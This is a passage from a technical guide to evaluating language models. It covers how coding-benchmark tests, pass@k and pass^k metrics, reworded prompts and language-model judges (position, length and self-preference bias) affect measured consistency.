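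Stricter tests can lower coding scores. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded HumanEval's test set about 80-fold, and the scores of models available then fell by up to 28.9%.

SWE-bench's tests can also pass incorrect patches. In one task, the charting library seaborn failed to fit a curve to data with missing values. The test covers only data with gaps in both the horizontal and the vertical values, so a patch that fails when only one of them has gaps can still pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes this case and reports that on 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, models can pass without resolving the issue.

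Tests can also reject correct programs. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 Verified tasks that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. These make up about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, and Epoch AI now rates it "Flawed". SWE-bench Pro also relies on developers' tests, so it could have the same two kinds of error.

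Tests that are too weak or too strict distort measures of consistency. When two wordings of a task produce programs that behave differently, weak tests may pass both, and the benchmark misses the inconsistency. When both programs are correct, overly strict tests may still fail one, and the benchmark records an inconsistency that no user would notice.

Differential fuzzing runs two programs on many random inputs and compares their outputs, so a tester doesn't have to rely on a fixed list of tests. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) used it in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* to compare C programs with a model's Rust translations. It could also compare two programs written from different wordings of the same description. Finding no difference within the time limit is strong evidence, but not proof, that small programs behave alike.

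### One success or all successes

A model whose output is partly random can write a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Chen and colleagues summarised repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests.

The simplest way to estimate this is to make *k* attempts at each problem and see whether any pass, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead made a larger number of attempts, *n* (they used 200), and counted how many passed, *c*. They then calculated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts drawn at random from those *n* would pass.

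There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. A draw contains no working program only if all *k* come from the *n* − *c* failures, and there are C(*n* − *c*, *k*) such draws. So the chance of getting at least one working program is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The benchmark score is the average of this over all problems.

The formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k* gives answers that are too low on average. With 5 passes in 10 attempts and *k* = 5, it gives 0.969, while the correct formula gives 0.996.

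For many uses, one success in several attempts isn't enough. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested models as customer-service agents, which need to handle every customer's request correctly. They proposed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Every attempt in the draw must now come from the *c* successes, so

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

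Suppose 5 of 10 attempts pass and *k* is 5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 attempts from 10. Only one of these contains all 5 failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 1/252, or 0.996. Only one contains all 5 successes, so pass^5 is 1/252, or 0.004. The table shows both measures for other numbers of passes.

| Attempts that pass, out of 10 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
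| 8 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |

Pass@5 counts a problem as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that fails half the time scores about 97%, nearly the same as one that never fails. A model that fails on one attempt in ten has about a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

When *k* is 1, both measures equal the share of attempts that pass. That share is a poor measure of consistency. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem on half its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model's pass@5 and pass^5 are also 50%. If the second passes exactly 5 of 10 attempts at each problem, its pass@5 is 99.6% and its pass^5 is 0.4%. A large gap between pass@k and pass^k means results vary from attempt to attempt on the same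 problem.

In *τ-bench*, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25%. If it had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would be about 2%, and if it always passed or always failed each task, pass^8 would be 61%. The actual figure suggests GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others. Some of the inconsistency comes from differences in the input, because another language model played the customer and could word the same request differently each time. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the figure is useful mainly as an example.

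Pass@k can even favour varied answers. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models scored best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random, which raises the chance that at least one of many attempts will work. This is useful if someone can test all 100 programs and keep one that passes, but without the tests it is hard to know which to keep. The version of their model trained further on correct functions solved 77.5% of HumanEval when one passing attempt out of 100 was enough, but only 44.5% when only the attempt with the highest average probability under the model counted.

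Some newer agent benchmarks, such as *T1-Bench* (2026), report both measures. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by pass@1 to separate consistency from ability, but this only partly works. If a model has the same chance *p* of success on every task, the ratio is *p*³/*p*, or *p*², so a more able model still gets a higher ratio.

### Reworded prompts and the worst of five

Repeated attempts at one prompt can't show the effect of rewording it. ReCode, a framework from 2022 for testing Python code generation, measures this with robust pass@k. Yang (2026), in the dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment*, includes ReCode as a chapter. With one attempt per prompt, the method works as follows:

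1. Take a problem and choose one kind of change, such as replacing words in the docstring with synonyms.
2. Apply it several times with different random choices. The usual number of versions, *s*, is 5.
3. Have the model write a program from each version.
4. Run the original tests on all five programs.
5. Count the problem as solved only if all five pass.

The robust pass rate is the share of problems solved in this sense, so it is a worst-case accuracy over five versions. ReCode also reports the robust drop and the share of problems whose result changed in either direction. The robust drop is the difference between the ordinary and robust pass rates, divided by the ordinary rate.

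ReCode applied a worst-case measure to three model families of the time, CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J. InCoder solved one problem from the original docstring but failed when the docstring had been translated into another language and back. A CodeGen model failed after a function was renamed. Scores dropped further when more versions of each problem were tested, as with any worst-case measure.

Rabbi and colleagues extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They tested six models on 164 problems, using 29 kinds of change to the docstring, the function name, the layout or the code itself. They also translated the stricter HumanEval tests, which average over 700 per problem instead of about 7. The table gives the results of docstring changes for the two strongest models, Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which have about 7 billion parameters each.

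| Model and language | Solved, original docstring | Solved in at least 3 of 5 versions | Solved in all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder, Java | 63% | 56% | 42% |
| Magicoder, C++ | 55% | 49% | 37% |
| Magicoder, JavaScript | 51% | 48% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, Java | 55% | 47% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, C++ | 57% | 53% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, JavaScript | 60% | 53% | 35% |

Magicoder's robust drop in Java is (63 − 42)/63, or 33%. Scores fall by 3 to 8 points if a problem needs three passes out of five, and by 18 to 28 points if it needs all five. Qwen2.5-Coder lost the most in Java and Magicoder in JavaScript, so Rabbi and colleagues' conclusion that C++ is the most fragile of the three languages doesn't hold here.

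One reason these drops may overstate the effect of wording is chance. Rabbi and colleagues say in one place that the models always took the most probable next word, and in another that they used a temperature of 0.2, which leaves some randomness. A model that passed each attempt with 90% probability, whatever the wording, would pass all five only 59% of the time, which is a robust drop of 34%. Running the original prompt five times would show how much of the drop comes from chance.

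The other reason is that some of the changes damage the text. In one docstring about selecting strings from a list, the software inserted synonyms that turned "start with a given prefix" into "start get down with a given impart prefix". Two people who checked 300 pairs of prompts rated their similarity at about 0.95 out of 1 on average, but their individual ratings agreed only slightly better than chance. A model that fails to understand a garbled prompt has a weakness, but not the same one as a model that gives different answers to two clear prompts.

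Some failures are still hard to excuse. A version of CodeGen wrote a correct JavaScript function when it was named "greatestCommonDivisor" but a wrong one when a typo changed the name to "grewtestCommonDivisor", even though the docstring still described the task clearly.

In these experiments, the model gets one chance to write each program, while coding agents can often run their code and correct it. Weiss and colleagues studied how such corrections affect translation from C to Rust. They altered the C code in ways that didn't change its behaviour, and sent error messages and wrong outputs back to the model. The choice of model had a large effect on success without this feedback, but when feedback was provided, the models differed less in both average success and robustness to the altered code. Results from single attempts may therefore be a poor guide to the robustness of a complete coding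 agent.

### Bug reports as users write them

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on SWE-bench tasks rewritten to resemble real requests. The study first examined 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88% of these, the user stated the problem and added little or nothing else. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Pro were that brief. Most of the real requests were also casual, while most benchmark issues were formal.

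They then made several versions of each of 381 tasks from the two benchmarks. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each issue into categories, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug, and rewrote them in a casual style. It left code, error messages and file paths unchanged. Seven models attempted the tasks three times each, using the same agent software and the original tests.

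All seven models scored lower on the realistic requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.1% to 36.7%. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second in the ranking.

To find the cause, Kim and colleagues varied style and information separately for four of the models. They compared the original issues with casual versions that contained the same information. They also measured the effect of removing the desired behaviour from bug reports, or the reason for wanting the feature from feature requests. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

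| Model | Bug fixes: casual style only | Bug fixes: desired behaviour removed | Features: casual style only | Features: reason removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −1.6 | −8.5 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.2 | −7.5 | +0.7 | −7.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | +0.9 | −8.8 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| MiMo V2.5 | +0.5 | −7.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

None of the eight style effects was statistically significant, but removing the description of the desired behaviour significantly lowered all four models' scores. Removing reproduction steps or details of the user's system made little difference on average. The lower scores on realistic requests therefore come mainly from missing information, not from casual phrasing. *Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier study, rewrote issues to resemble real users' requests but changed several properties of each issue at once, which makes it hard to tell these causes apart.

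This is encouraging evidence about style, but it doesn't establish phrasing invariance. DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 56.2% of the bug fixes with the original issues and 56.4% with the casual ones. Two single runs with those scores could have different outcomes on anywhere from almost none to 87% of the tasks. The experiment also tested only one casual style, and the unchanged error messages and code may have given the models most of the information they needed. Kim and colleagues tested none of the strongest models of the time, leaving out GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, among others.

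### When the description no longer fixes the answer

If a rewrite removes the desired behaviour from a bug report, the tests still check for it. A model that sensibly implements a different behaviour will fail them, but this doesn't show a lack of phrasing invariance, because the original and rewritten reports specify different tasks.

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, made such changes on purpose by having GPT-4 rewrite the HumanEval and MBPP descriptions to be incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers checked the results and corrected those that seemed unnatural or lacked the intended flaw. Seven models then wrote programs from the flawed descriptions, and the programs were scored with the original tests. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval for two of the models.

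| Description | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 86.0% |
| Incomplete | 45.1% | 61.1% |
| Ambiguous | 34.8% | 56.1% |
| Contradictory | 6.7% | 8.5% |

Larbi and colleagues describe these drops as a lack of robustness, but one of their own examples suggests that this is too harsh. An MBPP problem asks for the volume of a triangular prism, and the incomplete version leaves out the word "triangular". Given that version, the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input, which is a reasonable way to find the volume of a prism in general. The function fails only because the tests supply the measurements of the triangle and the length of the prism.

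A good programmer would ask the customer what an unclear description meant, but a test that accepts only finished code gives no credit for asking. Larbi and colleagues separately tested whether models could tell clear descriptions from unclear ones, and the best score was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This weakness is a better reason for concern than the falling pass rates.

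A study of reworded coding tasks measures phrasing invariance only if a competent programmer could tell from the new description alone what the tests require. The casually worded SWE-bench issues that keep all the original information should meet this condition, but the incomplete prism problem doesn't. Even a pass is hard to interpret when the description is contradictory, because the model may have guessed which of the conflicting requirements the tests would check or memorized the published problem during training.

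## Reading a conversation score given by a language model judge

Software can't grade a travel article or a piece of advice by running it, and there is no single correct text to compare it with, so benchmarks for open-ended conversation rely on a judge. The score may change because the tested model wrote something different, or because the judge scored the same text differently.

### How verdicts become a score

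*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two of the best-known conversation benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. For one question, the model writes a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

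The judge can grade one response at a time, usually from 1 to 10, or read two responses to the same question and choose the better one or declare a tie. Grading single responses requires fewer judgments when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But it can miss small differences between responses, and the grades may shift with a different judge.

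A judge's grades often disagree with the choices it makes when comparing the same responses. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 judges both grade responses and compare them in pairs. GPT-5-Chat's grades matched its choices most often, but only for 78% of pairs when the responses came from models of very different ability, and for 42% when they all came from one model. Some of the disagreement is probably because similar responses often get equal grades.

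AlpacaEval uses comparisons only. The tested model answers 805 instructions, and the judge compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline and a judge built on the same model gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline would score 50% against itself. The software randomises the order of the two responses.

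Arena-Hard works in a similar way with 500 difficult prompts. The benchmark's original judge was GPT-4 and its baseline was a different version of GPT-4, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that the judge writes its own answer to the prompt before analysing the two responses.

Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, where people judge the replies. A user types any question, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one before seeing the models' names. The site converts the votes into ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings gives the expected win rate of one against the other.

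Chatbot Arena covers a far greater variety of phrasings than a fixed list of prompts, because users write their own questions. But it doesn't systematically put the same question to a model in several wordings, so its ratings can't show whether a model is invariant to phrasing. Each pair of replies also usually gets only one vote, so the ratings can't show how consistent the voters are.

### Is it the model or the judge?

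Suppose a tester rewords an MT-Bench question and the model's grade falls from 8 to 6. The second reply may be worse, or the judge may have given different grades to two equally good replies. To find out, the tester can have the judge grade each reply several times. The variation among grades for the same reply is the judge's noise floor. If those grades often differ by two points, the drop is weak evidence that the second reply is worse.

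Standard conversation benchmarks give the tested model each prompt in only one wording, so they don't measure its phrasing invariance, however good the judge is. Equal grades for two wordings wouldn't show invariance either, because a model could recommend opposite things in two well-argued replies and get an 8 for both.

A conversation score can reflect the judge's preferences as well as the model's behaviour. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise or as detailed as possible, then had a language model judge compare these replies with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones. The concise version won 22.9% of the time and the detailed version 64.3%. The instructions changed what the model wrote, but the judge's bias towards longer replies probably accounted for much of the gap. When the researchers adjusted the scores to estimate win rates for replies of equal length, the range shrank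 to 41.9–51.6%.

The adjustment makes AlpacaEval harder to manipulate, but the experiment didn't test phrasing invariance. A request for brevity means something different from a request for detail, so a good model should respond to them differently.

### The swap test

The standard check for position bias in a judge is to show it the same two responses in both orders. Suppose responses X and Y are equally good, but the judge picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. If X always comes first, it wins 70% of the comparisons. If each response comes first half the time, X wins 70% in one order and 30% in the other, which averages to the correct 50%.

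The individual verdicts are much less reliable than this average. If the verdicts in the two orders are independent, the four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| | Y shown first, judge picks X | Y shown first, judge picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| X shown first, judge picks X | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| X shown first, judge picks Y | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% |

The judge picks the same response in both orders only 42% of the time (21% for each response). Averaging over the two orders removes the position bias from the win rate but does not make a single verdict more reliable.

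A judge that tossed a fair coin would pick the same response both times in 50% of cases, so most of the inconsistency here comes from the responses being equally good. The judge picks the first slot twice in 49% of cases but the second slot twice in only 9%, which indicates position bias.

Suppose a judge sees each pair of responses in both orders. If each verdict independently has a 70% chance of going to the first slot, the judge will pick the same response in both orders on about 42% of pairs. Another judge might always pick the first slot on 40% of pairs and always pick the same response, in either order, on the other 60%. It also picks the first slot 70% of the time overall, but it is consistent on 60% of pairs. A tester therefore has to measure consistency directly, because the first-slot rate doesn't determine it.

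Zheng and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to randomise the order of the responses, which works well over many comparisons. The other is to judge each pair in both orders, count a win only if the same response wins both times, and otherwise call it a tie. In the example, each response would then win 21% of the time and 58% of comparisons would be ties.

In an early swap test, GPT-3.5 wrote two answers to each opening question in MT-Bench, and the two were usually very similar. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of these pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude v1 on 24%. Renaming the two assistants in the instructions raised Claude v1's consistency to 56%, so much of its apparent position bias was a bias toward the name "Assistant A". Multiple-choice tests involve a similar distinction between favouring a slot and favouring a letter.

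### Order effects in newer judges

Feng and colleagues measured how the order of two answers affected a judge's verdict, using 1,120 pairs of answers. They counted a judge as inconsistent if reversing the order did not exactly reverse its verdict, so a tie in one order and a win in the other also counted as inconsistent.

| Judge | Inconsistent when the order changed |
|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 76.2% |
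| Qwen-3-4B | 44.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25.3% |

These figures include run-to-run variation, because a judge might also change its verdict if it saw the same order twice. Random variation can't fully explain Llama3-8B's figure, because a judge that chose independently at random, with no position bias, would be inconsistent at most two-thirds of the time. It would reach that maximum if it were equally likely to choose the first response, the second or a tie. For the other two judges, the figures alone can't separate position bias from random variation.

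Judges were inconsistent much more often when the answers were similar. For each of 650 questions, Feng and colleagues collected six answers from models of very different ability and another six from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 judges, was inconsistent on 7% of pairs from the mixed set and 25% of pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-Chat's figures were 14% and 44%.

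People also disagreed more on the similar answers. Twenty graduate students judged a sample of the same material, and their verdicts differed between the two orders on 14.5% of pairs from the mixed set and 33.2% of pairs from the single model. But different students judged each order, so these figures include disagreement between people as well as any effect of order, and don't show how often one person would change their mind.

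Judges differ in the direction of their position bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 judges on pairs of answers assembled from true and false statements, showing each pair in both orders. Ten judges preferred the first answer and five the second, though for a few the preference was negligible. The estimates imply that, given two otherwise equal answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pick the first about 80% of the time, while DeepSeek-chat would pick the second about 92% of the time.

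If a judge's bias is constant, running both orders is enough to remove it. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show this using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that X wins divided by the probability that Y wins. Let *q* be the judge's preference for X over Y regardless of position, and *b* its preference for the first slot. Then

log-odds with X first = *q* + *b*

log-odds with Y first = *q* − *b*

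Half the sum of the two log-odds is *q*, and half the difference is *b*. With only one order, the two can't be separated.

For example, suppose X is slightly worse than Y and would win 40% of the time without position bias, and the judge's bias toward the first slot is as strong as in the swap test above. X then wins 61% of the time when it is first, which makes it appear to be the better response, and 22% when it is second. The average is 41.5%, close to the correct 40%.

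A judge's position bias may vary between tasks. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Among pairs where its verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first text in 97% of the readability pairs but only 3% of the essay pairs. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another. Judging each pair in both orders on the task itself avoids this problem.

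The instructions should also allow ties. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a judge has to choose and each response wins half the time, the results can't show whether the judge had real preferences that balanced out or couldn't tell the responses apart.

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a judge's other preferences. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, five judges favoured answers with extra wording that added no content. Taking the majority verdict over both orders left the share of best answers found at 61%, while correcting for the extra wording raised it to 85%. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, averaged over both orders for all but one of their judges and still found that most judges favoured answers in English over answers in other languages.

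### Repeating the comparison and rewording the instructions

A judge can also change its verdict when it repeats the same comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used 29 questions, each with two good responses, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare every pair 50 times. The flip rate for a question is the share of a judge's 50 verdicts that differed from its most common one. The average was 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The instability was concentrated in about a quarter of the questions, which had flip rates above 20%.

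The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate, because either run can give the less common verdict. If a judge picks X 80% of the time and Y 20%, the flip rate is 20% but two independent runs disagree 32% of the time.

The study also randomised the order of the responses, so its flip rates mix run-to-run variation with position bias. Making the judge choose its most probable words lowered the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The study attributes the remaining flips to variation in the computing system, but position bias may account for some of them.

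Grades were no steadier, with repeated grades for the same response having a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The average difference between the two responses to a question was smaller, at 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If one response gets a single grade of 9 and the other a single grade of 8, that is therefore weak evidence that the first is better.

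The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took instructions from six kinds of judging task and had Claude 3 Opus reword each set four times. One version asked "Is the response understandable?" and another asked whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. Human reviewers checked that the versions asked for the same judgement. Five models then used all five versions to judge 12 collections of text, with randomness almost switched off.

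Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Repeated runs with identical instructions scored 0.89. For reworded versions of the instructions, the paper's text reports 0.24, but the values in its results table average 0.40. Even 0.40 is a large drop, about the same as the drop to 0.39 when they kept the instructions unchanged and raised the temperature to 0.7. Human annotators using the same reworded instructions scored 0.80.

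Agreement was higher for concrete questions, such as whether the evidence supported an answer (0.69), than for general quality on a ten-point scale (0.28). But kappa counts a change from 7 to 8 as the same amount of disagreement as a change from 1 to 10. This may be why low agreement on general quality didn't always affect the rankings. When a judge used the ten-point scale to rank four models on everyday dialogues, all five versions of the instructions gave the same order.

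On a question-answering task, by contrast, a model's rank changed in 43% of comparisons between versions, and so did the top-ranked model in some cases. The four models may have been more closely matched on that task, which would make their order easier to change. On the three collections where it could be checked, the correlation between judges and people also barely depended on the version. A reworded instruction can change many individual grades without making the judge better or worse on average, much as a reworded question can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy.

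### Replacing the judge

The early argument for using language model judges was that they agree with people. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. If several judges agreed with people this well, replacing one with another should make little difference.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) used 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems, each with a vote from the user who asked the question. Five language model judges compared the same replies in both orders, and a system won only if the judge chose it both times. Han and Kim preregistered their predictions and analysis before collecting the results. They disclosed that they dropped a sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing some results.

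They predicted that the judges would disagree with people on many single comparisons but still rank the systems in much the same order. The judges did disagree with people on many comparisons, with a median agreement, corrected for chance, of only 0.22, and their rankings of the systems were not close to people's either. Nine systems make 36 pairs, and the last column of the table shows how many of these each judge ranked in the opposite order to the human votes, calculated from the paper's rank correlations.

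| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Same result in three repeats | Pairs ranked in the opposite order to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 15 |

A random ranking would reverse 18 pairs on average, so GPT-6 Luna did only slightly better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, the judge least affected by a change of order, followed the human ranking less closely than two smaller models. This shows that a judge can be consistent without matching people's preferences, but it doesn't make the judge's verdicts worse, since users may favour responses for poor reasons.

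Close contests explain only some of the differences. Han and Kim looked separately at 23 pairs of systems where the human votes clearly favoured one. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the same system as people in 22 of them. Luna picked a clear winner in 14 and agreed with people on only 7. Luna's verdicts combined results from both orders of presenting the answers, so a constant preference for one position can't explain the disagreement.

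Checking one judge's conclusion against that of a judge from another company helped only in some cases. Luna and Haiku agreed on a clear winner for only 8 of the 23 pairs, and they matched the human votes on 7 of those. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same 22 correct conclusions and made the same mistake, so using both added nothing. Without human votes, a tester couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

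Many judges can also agree on a response that the user didn't prefer. Han and Kim cite a 2026 analysis by the team behind Chatbot Arena that used twelve judges. When all twelve chose the same response, the user who had voted agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably random variation in people's votes, since each comparison had only one vote.

### Do inconsistent verdicts spoil a ranking?

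Brocai and Becker argue that critics make too much of inconsistency, because it mostly affects pairs that are nearly equal. Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. Each item *i* has a strength θ*ᵢ*, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*))

If two items' strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger item should win 52.5% of the time. If they differ by 3, it should win about 95% of the time. A changed verdict on the close pair is almost as likely as the original, so we learn little from it about either the items or the judge. A win for the weaker item in the distant pair strongly suggests a mistake, but the usual consistency rate counts both changes equally.

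Brocai and Becker tested the argument on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. Six judges compared pairs in both orders. The table shows results for three of the judges on the school texts, with pairs grouped by how far apart people had rated them.

| Judge | Consistent, all pairs | Consistent, closest quarter | Consistent, most distant quarter | Rank correlation with people |
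|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 78% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, yet they ranked the texts about equally well. Across all six judges and both sets of texts (12 data points), ranking accuracy correlated strongly with consistency on the most distant pairs (0.90). Its correlation with consistency on all pairs was 0.56 and not statistically significant, but with so few data points, this is only weak evidence that overall consistency doesn't matter.

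Xu and colleagues' results also fit this argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was strongly biased toward the first slot, yet it found all of the best answers in their tests, where answers often differed clearly in quality. Brocai and Becker's reply is convincing for someone who needs a rough ranking of a varied group of models and can run many comparisons in both orders.

It is weaker for leaderboards of the best models. These models are often close in ability, so the top places depend on comparisons between closely matched models, which matter least in a varied group. Brocai and Becker acknowledge this and note that their tests used school texts and essays instead of chatbot replies.

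Their reply also doesn't protect a ranking from a judge with the wrong preferences. GPT-6 Luna disagreed with people on half of the clear pairs where it reached a conclusion. More verdicts from Luna would make its ranking more precise but no closer to the human one.

Many uses of judges depend on single verdicts, such as choosing which of several replies to send to a user or testing phrasing invariance. To test phrasing invariance, a tester might ask a model the same question in two wordings, then ask the judge whether one reply is better. Both replies come from the same model, so they will often be similar in quality. Feng and colleagues found judges inconsistent on 25–57% of pairs when one model had written all the answers. A tester who didn't measure the judge's inconsistency could easily mistake it for inconsistency in the model.

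### Separating quality from the judge's taste

Suppose a judge prefers a detailed response to a short one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. The detailed response may be better, or the judge may simply like detail. The same verdicts fit several explanations:

| Quality advantage of the detailed response | Judge's liking for detail | Total log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
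| −1 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the detailed response is actually worse.

Comparing responses can't separate their quality from the judge's liking for detail if each response has its own unknown quality. Xu and colleagues prove that adding any amount to the quality of every detailed response, and subtracting the same amount from the judge's liking for detail, leaves the probability of every verdict unchanged. They confirmed this in 48 tests with real judges. Even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about how to divide the total between quality and liking for detail. A statistical correction meant to remove the bias therefore relies on an assumption, typically that quality and detail are unrelated.

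Position bias doesn't have this problem, because a tester can move a response without changing it. Adding detail changes the response itself.

To measure a judge's biases, Xu and colleagues write the same content in a short and a detailed form and assume that the two are equally good. Any preference between them must then come from the judge's liking for detail or for a position, and showing each pair in both orders separates these two causes. Comparing such pairs provided information about the judge's preferences, and more pairs provided more. The assumption was reasonable in their experiment because the extra words added no content, but in a real conversation the user may need the extra explanation.

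The length adjustment in AlpacaEval relies on a related assumption, that the effect of length is separate from quality. Dubois and colleagues model the log-odds of a win as the sum of three effects: the difference between the two models, the difference in length between their responses, and the difficulty of the instruction. They estimate all three, then set the length effect to zero. They can estimate the length effect because each model's replies vary in length across the 805 instructions. But if a model's longer replies are also more complete, setting that effect to zero removes some real quality.

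Tests against human judgements show that such corrections can help or harm. On a set of responses designed so that the worse one looked more attractive, correcting for length and formatting raised one judge's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%. Xu and colleagues fitted the correction using those labels, which gave them information that comparisons alone wouldn't provide. On a set of news summaries where people also rated longer ones higher, 43% of the best summaries were found with a length correction, compared with 52% without it.

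Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, is hard to isolate. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, that Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher, and that GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They drew no firm conclusion, partly because it is difficult to rewrite a response in another model's style without changing its quality.

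In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini preferred "response A" on 21 of 29 questions, which the study reports as position bias. But it had also written every response A, so it may have been favouring its own work, as the study acknowledges. In the newer comparison by Han and Kim, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own companies more than human voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, and GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems over those of its own maker, OpenAI.

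When a question has a recorded correct answer, the judge can grade replies against it instead of by preference. For other questions, a tester can collect some human comparisons and keep a correction only if it improves the judge's agreement with them. But people may also favor long replies, as Dubois and colleagues note AlpacaEval's makers had found, and a comparison with human votes would then miss the bias.

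## Rewording questions without changing their answers

A test of phrasing invariance needs several wordings of each question with the same correct answer. If a rewording changes the correct answer, a model that answers the new question correctly will look inconsistent. Researchers usually have another language model write the rewordings, because a large test may need hundreds of thousands of them. They then have to find and discard the faulty ones, and recent studies differ widely in how carefully they do this.

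### Choosing what to change

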